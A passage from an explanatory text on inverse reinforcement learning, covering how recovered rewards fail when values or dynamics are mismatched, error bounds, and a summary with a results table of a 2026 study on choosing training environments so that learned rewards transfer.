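The formula also fails if the true reward is given for moves instead of states. In the example with squares A and B, the reward was for entering G, and V* was 0.9 at A, 1 at B and 0 at G. Since the agent can stay in B, the formula gives B a reward of 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 and every other state 0. The agent therefore waits in B, as it did when its reward was V*.

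If the values belong to a policy that isn't optimal, the engineer has to subtract the next value under that policy instead of the best next value. When the values were learned from a person's judgements, the engineer has to use the dynamics that person believed in, which may differ from the real ones. Estimation errors in the values also affect the recovered rewards. If each value is wrong by at most ε, each reward can be wrong by up to (1 + γ)ε. At γ = 0.9, that is 1.9ε per step and up to 19ε in the discounted total over an endless episode.

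### Demonstrations from several environments

Another way to separate reward from dynamics is to watch the expert in more than one environment. When the door is open, an expert who wants to reach G behaves like one who likes pushing the door, but when it is locked, only the expert who wants to reach G takes the corridor. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) report that earlier work had shown that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to resolve the ambiguity. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they ask which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain.

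Their method measures how much the expert's behaviour in each available environment would change if the reward changed. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where one would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Demonstrations in an environment cannot reveal parts of the reward that have no effect on behaviour there, such as potential-based terms and the rewards of unreachable states.

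Villin and colleagues prove that the learner's loss in return in an unseen environment has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but had no effect in any of the training environments, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. For example, if a cellar was shut in every training environment, the demonstrations can't show whether the expert would avoid it.

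In their experiments, each method received 100 demonstrations from a training set of ten random environments with 20 states and five actions. The researchers then measured the worst loss across 1,000 new environments. In one kind of training set, the environments all differed from one another to a similar degree, while in the other, some were much alike and others very different. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

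| Method | Similar degree of difference | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a reward, choosing the most informative environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Learn a reward, taking the environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learn a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copy the expert's behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With only one training environment, learning a reward worked worse than copying the expert. The usual argument for inverse reinforcement learning is that rewards transfer better than behaviour, which was true here only when the demonstrations came from several environments. Choosing the environments well mattered most when the differences between them were uneven.

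In a second test, with 100 random mazes, choosing environments worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did with 100. The method often picked mazes that were impossible to solve. If walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, an expert who prefers one reachable square will still head for it. The expert in these experiments moved at random, which showed that all the reachable squares had the same reward.

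These results cover small environments in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The simulated expert was optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. Villin and colleagues show that an imperfect expert adds an error proportional to how far it falls short of optimal, and they leave larger problems to future work. They also describe two other recent approaches. Hao and colleagues (2026) give guarantees for moving from one training environment to one particular target, provided the demonstrations cover the situations that arise in the target. Lazzati and Metelli (2026) choose a reward that is robust to the ambiguity that remains when several rewards fit the data.
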